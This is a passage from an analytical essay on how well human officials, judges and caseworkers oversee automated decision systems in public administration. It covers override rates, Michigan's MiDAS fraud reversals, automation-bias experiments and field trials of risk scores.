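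Clerks could do this because they entered many of the answers themselves. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and its fixed answers from job seekers to prevent abuse, so the clerk had to choose a listed answer based on the conversation. Registering mainly for health insurance added 4 points, while registering mainly for help finding work added none. If a person mentioned both reasons and scored 62 points with the first, the clerk could choose the second instead, lowering the score to 58 and moving the person from the third category to the second without any disagreement with the algorithm appearing in the record.

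An analyst with the full data could check whether staff were steering results by plotting the total scores. If they were, an unusually large number of people would have scores just below 60. But the ministry kept the questions and scoring rules secret until a leak revealed the questionnaire and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group, won a court case to obtain the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska argue in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access often prevents outsiders from knowing whether an agency applied a statistical model correctly or used reliable data. Without that access, outsiders cannot estimate the error rate they need to interpret an override rate.

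### The Home Office: what counts as accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case a caseworker should consider next and for what action. The department asks staff to respond explicitly to these recommendations. IPIC applies rules the department wrote rather than learning from past cases. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool then lists the remaining results in order.

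A member of Home Office staff accepts or rejects each of the tool's recommendations. In the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. The decision let the department keep parts of its documents on the tool secret.

These answers would still be an imperfect measure of disagreement. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the department's main casework system. If a caseworker accepts one, reads the file and then decides against the action, that decision overrules the tool but would be recorded as an acceptance. The true override rate could be higher than the rejection rate.

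The design of the screen may have the opposite effect. The campaign group Privacy International notes that staff can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. It asks what would stop officials who face targets and backlogs from accepting recommendations because that is less work. The Home Office says it has no target for acceptances, but this only partly answers the question, because a target for the number of cases completed would also reward quick agreement.

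The department says it checks all the data and rules once a year, using a random sample from a feature or rule. This could reveal outdated records or a badly written rule, but not whether caseworkers notice these problems, unless the checkers also looked at what staff did with the recommendations.

The scope of the tool's influence is also disputed. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritise and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. A complaint by Privacy International (2025) examines rules on preparing people's return, failed applications under the post-Brexit settlement scheme, and digital reporting as a condition of immigration bail. Both descriptions could be right, because a tool can select whose bail conditions an official looks at without recommending what those conditions should be.

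The override rate also excludes cases ranked so low that no caseworker reaches them. A wrongly low ranking could delay a case for months without being recorded as an error.

### When software summarises the evidence

Officials have nothing to override when AI prepares the evidence and leaves the decision to them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two such tools. One summarises the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview. The other finds and summarises the department's policy information about a country. The department hoped to speed up both tasks, which take decision-makers a substantial amount of time.

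An applicant might mention late in a long interview that the police arrested her brother for attending the same meetings, and the summary might leave this out. An official who reads only the summary could then refuse the claim without knowing about the arrest. One who reads the whole transcript would find the omission but save little time. Much of the time saved therefore depends on officials trusting the summary for the parts of the interview they do not read.

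The agency would need a different measure for a tool that summarizes transcripts. It could record how often officials open the original transcript, or give the same case to two officials, one with the summary and one without, and compare their decisions. Omissions matter more than clumsy wording here, because an official who reads only the summary can't tell that something is missing.

Outsiders have only limited access to such data. The Home Office published a research note on its evaluation in April 2025 but refused a request for information about the evaluation of AI pilots in asylum processing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) upheld that refusal on 8 June 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), citing exemptions for policy-making and for information that others had supplied in confidence.

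### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency produced more informative evidence by reopening its old decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify supposedly fraudulent benefit claims and assess penalties. MiDAS resolved some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from this period that people had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

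| Who handled the original case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an earlier, higher figure of 93 per cent, based on a review of only some of the cases. The final figure of 85 per cent covers many more cases.

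If a reversal means that a finding was wrong, findings that had gone through an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as those that had not. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so this difference does not show that they caught about half of the computer's errors. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. These cases may have differed from the others before any investigator looked at them.

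The table also counts only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out everyone whom investigators cleared. This could greatly change what the figures mean. Suppose the computer's suspicions were wrong 85 per cent of the time in both groups, and investigators never cleared anyone who had committed fraud. Out of every 100 people under suspicion, 15 would be guilty and 85 innocent. If investigators cleared 73 of the innocent people, they would penalise the other 12 along with the 15 guilty ones. Of those 27 penalties, 12 (44 per cent) would be wrong, even though investigators had caught 73 of the computer's 85 errors (86 per cent).

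If the agency had instead sent investigators stronger cases, in which the computer was wrong only 44 per cent of the time, they could have approved every one and produced the same 44 per cent. The published figures are therefore consistent with investigators catching 86 per cent of the computer's errors or none of them. A count of the cases they dropped would help to distinguish the two possibilities, because they would have cleared nearly three people for each one they penalised if they caught 86 per cent of the errors, and nobody if they approved every case.

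Even on the favourable reading, reviewers later reversed more than two in five of the fraud findings that investigators had allowed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals. At that point, about halfway through this part of the work, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

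| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The most common reason closely resembles the error in Robodebt, except that here averaging could make people who had worked only part of a quarter look as if they had committed fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

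An investigator who followed the agency's approach would have confirmed the accusation. About 34 of every 100 reviewed cases were reversed because of averaging, and about 13 for all other reasons combined. Changing the rule on evidence would probably have prevented more wrong findings than asking investigators to follow the old one more carefully.

Some of the other reasons reflect worse on the original review than others. Investigators could not have considered information that arrived later, though some might have obtained it by waiting or asking again. The roughly 340 cases without an overpayment are harder to excuse, because by the agency's own account a fraud finding cannot stand unless the person received too much money.

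A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency often had difficulty getting. Some of these claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency could no longer prove it. In most of the reversals in the final review, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system could therefore correctly identify an overpayment but wrongly classify it as fraud, and a reviewer who checked only the amount would have missed the error.

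The agency was also reviewing its own work under pressure from politicians and the public, which might have made its staff too willing to reverse decisions or too willing to defend them. Independent judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016. That figure covers more than fraud cases and, as with the appeals against Australia's aged care levels, it depends on who chose to challenge a decision and what new evidence they brought.

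### The records that would remove the ambiguity

An agency can estimate both the system's error rate and the catch rate if it checks a random sample of approvals as well as a sample of overrides. Let $r$ be the override rate, $a$ the share of approvals that turn out to be wrong, and $b$ the share of overrides that replaced a right output. Then:

$$e = (1-r)a + r(1-b)$$

$$c = \frac{r(1-b)}{e}$$

The first equation adds the errors that officials missed to the errors they caught. The second divides the errors they caught by that total. Suppose experts reviewed 1,000 approved cases from the imaginary office with poor review and found 96 wrong, then examined all 59 overrides and found 9 unjustified. The equations would give a system error rate of about 10 per cent and a catch rate of about 5 per cent. If the experts had instead found no mistakes in the 1,000 approvals, the office could be 95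 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all its approvals were wrong.

Checking only the overrides would give $b$ but not $a$. Nevada's employment department, for instance, planned to investigate the cases where a referee disagreed with an AI draft. This could show whether those referees had good reasons to object, but not how many bad drafts other referees had signed.

The experts should reach their own decisions before they see the system's output, or they may defer to it as the original reviewers did. It also helps to have two experts decide some of the same cases independently. If they often disagree, the agency does not know the right answers well enough to calculate an error rate.

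Planted test cases measure the catch rate more directly. The agency inserts outputs it knows are wrong into the normal workload and counts how many of them officials correct. If they correct 3 out of 60, the estimated catch rate is 5 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. Staff must keep any planted error that officials miss from affecting a real person. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because officials might easily spot a claimant aged 200 but miss a wage assigned to the wrong month.

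The time officials spend on each case is easier to collect. If a file takes ten minutes to read and most approvals take 30 seconds, officials cannot have read most of the files they approved. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review, since an official may leave a file open while answering the telephone. Agencies should look at the spread of times as well as the average, because a few difficult cases can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of instant approvals.

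A comparison like Michigan's would be far more useful if the agency chose at random which flagged cases went to an investigator and kept a record of everyone the investigator cleared. Any large difference in wrongful penalties would then be due to the investigation, not to the kind of case.

Agencies have little existing evidence to rely on. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in American public benefits, acknowledges that research has not settled which form of oversight suits this work. It advises agencies to give reviewers enough time and support to overturn the system's decisions, and then to monitor whether the arrangement brings the benefits they wanted. The report also asserts that human oversight improves results, but the paper it cites for this is Green's critique of policies that require such oversight, so its advice to monitor matters more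 than this general claim.

Most agencies will not collect such data without a reason to. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". To give them a legal incentive, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts defer to an agency that has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The record of versions would also help in interpreting override rates, because if a supplier replaces a model in July, the rate for the whole year mixes officials' reactions to two different systems.

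Caputo argues that an agency could often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. This works well for estimating the system's error rate. But the share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on who they are, how many cases they have and what their manager allows, so an agency would have to measure it again when those conditions change. An office where nobody opens the files could still do well in an audit that covered only the software.

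## Experiments: whether people catch a system's mistakes

In experiments, researchers choose the system's errors, so they can directly measure how often people catch them, which agency records seldom allow. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as whether advice comes from a computer or a person. The results look contradictory, because people follow a machine against clear evidence in some experiments and ignore good advice in others.

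### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also explains why monitoring a reliable machine is hard. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without practice. A benefits officer who once calculated payments by hand and now only approves them will be slower to spot a wrong figure, and will see so few errors that checking for them may seem pointless.

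Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured the effect of automation on decisions in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, and half also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Aviation Today reports that the students without the computer did better, with far higher response rates, even though both groups could read the same instruments.

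*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from Skitka's research group, compared how people handled identical events with and without a computer aid. People missed events because they had the aid rather than because they were careless in general, but the aid modestly improved their performance on the events it handled correctly.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it works. Suppose people working alone respond correctly to 90 per cent of events. With an aid, they respond correctly to 95 per cent of the events it flags but only 60 per cent of those it misses. If $s$ is the share of events it flags, the aid improves the total when:

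$$0.95s + 0.60(1-s) > 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > 0.857$$

An aid that flagged 95 per cent of events would pass this test easily. But for the 5 per cent it missed, the chance of a correct response would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. In a government office, the missed cases could be those of people with unusual circumstances, whom the system handles worst and who most need an alert official.

More accurate software can make reviewers less alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an agency replaces a system that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases with one that is wrong in 1 per cent, and its reviewers go from catching 60 per cent of the system's errors to catching 10 per cent.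 In 1,000 cases, reviewers would correct one error instead of 60, but the public would still be better off because 9 errors would remain instead of 40.

### Advice that fits what people already think

Unlike Skitka's students, who watched instruments, most officials judge people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied judgements about people in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

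In a second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype is called selective adherence.

Selective adherence could make a system's results unfair even if its errors fell equally on everyone. Say a system wrongly marks down 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority. If reviewers correct 60 of the errors about the majority but only 40 of those about the minority, the minority is left with 60 wrong results and the majority with 40.

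In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They too trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. An officer whose intuition is right will therefore probably resist a wrong recommendation, but a fair system may fail to correct a biased officer.

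The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent a system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

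One group chose without help, another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers had warned participants that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

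Professionals who chose without help tended to prefer women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

Participants nevertheless gave the advice little weight. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it would help, rather than automation bias. That fairly describes most individual choices. But the 477 people with the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices in total, and a small influence in the same direction was enough to reverse the group's gender preference.

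The Commission's accounts emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow an AI that wasn't programmed to be fair as one that was. Both findings are true, but the second matters more for policy because a reviewer has to treat the two kinds of AI differently to prevent discrimination.

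Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. They may still have been right to resist it, because the AI was trained on data from the same 528 people it was assessing and might have done worse with new applicants. The professionals were also choosing between two people, while an official usually reviews one finished decision.

### Answering before the advice arrives

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Participants compared the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they answered, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human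 analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

They did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The pattern fits that explanation, but the researchers did not assign people their knowledge of AI, so another difference between the groups could account for it.

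The curve also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures reliance rather than mistakes. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by deferring to a system described as well tested. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got every practice round wrong.

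Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
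| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the last row are more useful for judging review than the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake.

The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public group.

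West Point teaches its students about AI and decision-making, which may explain the gap, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had been admitted to a selective academy, had volunteered for a small course credit, and took part three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for everything that leads a person to West Point. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap.

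They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make this failure far more common than following bad advice. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, and so to count some people as rejecting advice they had no need to follow. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds offered AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, which is about the number expected if no rounds were excluded.

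Experiments by Green and Chen show that advice from a risk score can make people more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the score itself. Green draws on this work to argue that people often become more accurate with an algorithm's advice but usually misjudge when to depart from it. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a score gets 20 wrong and a person working alone gets 35 wrong. When shown the score, the person departs from it in 25 cases, correcting 8 of its errors and introducing 17 new ones. The person then gets 29 cases wrong, which is fewer than when working alone but more than the score.

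### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from what each experiment used as its baseline.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | People with and without a computer aid | Whether a human assistant would have had the same effect |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | The same prediction from an algorithm and an expert | Whether people catch wrong advice from either |
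| Gaudeul and colleagues | Choices with a fair AI, a discriminatory AI and no AI | Whether a reviewer would overturn a finished decision |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Answers before and after advice | What people do when they see the advice first |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public | Whether training made the difference |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, but this doesn't mean that participants caught the algorithm's mistakes. A participant who would accept the same wrong prediction from either shows no automation bias on their measure, though an official who did so would still let the error through.

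In the aircraft experiments, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and changing that answer meant admitting a mistake. An official who opens a file with the system's recommendation at the top has no earlier answer to defend. Officials who see the recommendation first may therefore follow wrong advice more often than the low rates in these experiments suggest.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that time pressure and complexity may increase overreliance on automated systems. It also suggests that the type of task and the degree of automation indicate whether people will trust a system too much or too little. Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most participants in the aircraft experiments did not follow bad advice, even with at most 10 seconds to give their first answer. That is half the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described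 spending on each target, although Kahn and colleagues consider this kind of report probably wrong.

Expertise gives people a basis for disagreeing with a system, as it did for the cadets and the Dutch police, but it doesn't make them right. Professionals in the Commission's experiment thought they could judge applicants' softer qualities better than an AI, but those given advice earned no more than those without it.

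Horowitz and Kahn summarise earlier research showing that people tend to be warier of algorithms when the stakes are higher. In follow-up interviews, the human resources and banking professionals likewise said they would accept AI support more readily for trivial decisions. Government work complicates this, because a decision that is very important to a claimant can be routine for the official who makes 50 a day.

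Some errors are also much easier to spot than others. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that millions of people have easily spotted false statements by language models such as ChatGPT, but users don't know about the ones they missed. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false answers rather than obvious failures. The experiments with aircraft and applicants used short recommendations or grades, so they are weak evidence of how well an official would catch a missing fact in a fluent summary of an asylum interview.

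### Changes to the reviewer's task

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that overreliance can be reduced by "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people stop and think about a problem before they accept an answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments always formed their own view before seeing the advice. No group saw the advice first, so these experiments cannot show how much that order helped.

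Having officials decide every case before they see the system's answer would take as much staff time as working without the software. For an office with 1,000 cases a week at ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours a week. Doing this for a random tenth of cases would take about 17 hours. It would keep officials in practice and show how often they disagree with the system, but it would not protect the people in the other 900 cases.

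Managers can also require reviewers to give reasons, or hold them accountable in other ways. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. But telling people they are accountable doesn't necessarily make them feel it. In an experiment with airline pilots, the researchers' attempts to impose accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

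Requiring officials to give reasons only when they disagree with the system can also backfire, because it makes agreeing quicker. Australia's aged care assessors face this requirement when they use the override function. Requiring a reason in both cases removes that difference, but it slows down every file, and officials could paste in the same sentence each time. It might be better to ask officials for a fact from the file that the system did not use, because they could not answer without opening the file.

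Explanations have done little to help reviewers. They had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust in the policing system. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. The generic AI still influenced the professionals in Italy and Germany, even though they could see on their screens that it was marking women down.

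*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis to argue, plausibly, that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions. They are most likely to help when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. For example, a note saying "income taken from the March payslip, page 4" lets an official check a figure in seconds, but a list of 30 weighted factors may take longer to understand than the case itself.

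The form of the advice may matter as much as any explanation. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. An agency could apply the finding by having software list the relevant evidence and the points in dispute without recommending an outcome. This would save less time than a direct answer, and the official would still depend on the software to list everything relevant.

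Training is promising but poorly tested. The cadets' advantage may have come from their education, but that was a long course of study at an institution that prepares them for life-or-death decisions, and a one-hour online module may not have the same effect. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a brief introduction to AI could even increase reliance on it, by moving people from knowing nothing to knowing a little. Practice at the task itself may be safer, since people who were good at identifying aircraft deferred less.

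Such practice works only if people find out whether they were right. In the Commission's follow-up interviews, professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. An agency that already plants errors to measure how often officials catch them could provide feedback by telling officials afterwards which ones they missed. Lyell and Coiera found that people are more vigilant when a system's accuracy varies, which gives some reason to expect planted errors to help, but these experiments did not test them as a remedy. Too many planted errors would waste officials' time and could teach them to distrust a good system.

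Reducing the load on reviewers may also help. *Computer Says No* cites a finding that people show less automation bias when a task demands less of their attention. An agency could give each reviewer fewer cases or, more cheaply, show the evidence next to the result on the screen.

### What a short experiment misses about a working day

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, and about half the advice they received was wrong. An official with a quota of 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the official will see about three errors in 300 files a week. Months of correct answers could build up the kind of reliance Spatola describes, but a ten-round experiment cannot reproduce it.

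Disagreeing with the system also takes more effort for an official than for a participant in an experiment, who can change an answer with one click. If an override requires 40 minutes of writing and a conversation with a manager, it takes up time the official could have spent on five other files. Someone who would correct an error in a laboratory might notice it at work and let it pass.

Most experiments also test people one at a time, without an employer's rules. The interviewed professionals saw themselves as representing their company and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their own view of fairness. In 2003, failures involving the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting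 to the automated settings. Testing each operator for personal bias could have missed this practice, because the operators were doing what their organisation expected.

Officials also have some advantages over participants. They can phone a claimant, ask a colleague or recognise an employer whose records are always late. An experiment that gives everyone the same six facts about an applicant removes this extra knowledge, which is the main reason for having a person review the case.

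## Field studies of judges and child welfare staff

Officials often overrule software in practice. The best evidence comes from studies of American judges and child welfare workers who receive risk scores but are free to ignore them. They depart from the scores too often to count as rubber stamps, though this does not always improve their decisions.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

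Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores reports from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare, criminal justice and health services. Workers did not have to follow the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation if the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home.

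The county later found that the tool had misread some database entries as zero, so some of the scores shown to workers were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues used this fault to compare how workers treated correct and incorrect scores, using data on 11,802 reports.

| Score on the worker's screen | Which reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
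| 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Score was right or too high | About 30% |
| Flagged for supervisor approval | All flagged reports | 66% |
| Flagged for supervisor approval | Reports the tool should not have flagged | 57% |

Workers did not investigate reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, as they would have if they had simply followed the screen. Even when the fault had lowered a high-risk family's score by more than 12 points, they were about as likely to send an investigator. Their choices also look sound in hindsight. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose score was underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

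Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57 per cent of the families the tool should not have flagged. Some of the calls about these families may have justified a visit whatever the score, so the remaining 43 per cent does not measure how often workers caught the tool's errors. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports a slight automation bias in the cases that needed a supervisor's approval.

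Workers took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 per cent of the families whom a correct score would have flagged, up from 58 per cent before. The share of all families they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

### Trials in other child protection agencies

The hotline study could not show whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in another US county by randomly choosing which of 4,681 reported families had a score that staff could consult. Teams of about five social workers decided together, within minutes, whether to investigate each family. They consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

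Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not achieve this by investigating more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that, because the score summarised the family's past, they were free to discuss what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that people with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this comparison is weaker than the finding on injuries because no group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm.

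In a later trial, supervisors responded more directly to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Fewer children later had another maltreatment report.

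Scores can also have very little effect. In a large western county, a technical limit let screening teams see scores only in the morning. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares morning and afternoon teams, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families but treated higher-risk families no differently, and the small effect faded with time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, so she had reason to hope for a larger effect.

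The teams did not rely more on the score as they got used to it, and its influence faded in some courts too.

### What judges do with risk scores

After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms, such as paying bail. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in this decision. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the change found that judges set bail differently at first but released only slightly more people, and gradually returned to their old habits.

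A recommendation can influence judges more than the score behind it does. Albright, an economist who also studied Kentucky, compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation reducing a judge's liability for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool supported release.

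In July 2002 Virginia began scoring the risk of reoffending among people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. The state set a cut-off to pick out the 25 per cent with the lowest risk, and a ticked box on the judge's worksheet showed that they were recommended for an alternative punishment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were otherwise much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

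The box therefore affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative got one. Harsher sentences for high scorers offset lighter sentences for low scorers, so total imprisonment did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Prosecutors share responsibility for these results, because they negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve.

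Judges departed from the scores most consistently for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. After judges began receiving the scores, the likelihood of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the scores, it would have risen by 15 points.

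### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived, effectively randomising which ones came to the judge with a score, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

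In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out what the tool would have recommended in every case, including those where the judge never saw its advice.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

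The left-hand column shows that the judge would have agreed with the tool in about 70 per cent of cases without any influence from it. Agencies' own records rarely contain a comparable baseline. The recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so an observer who attributed all the agreement in the right-hand column to deference would have greatly overstated its effect.

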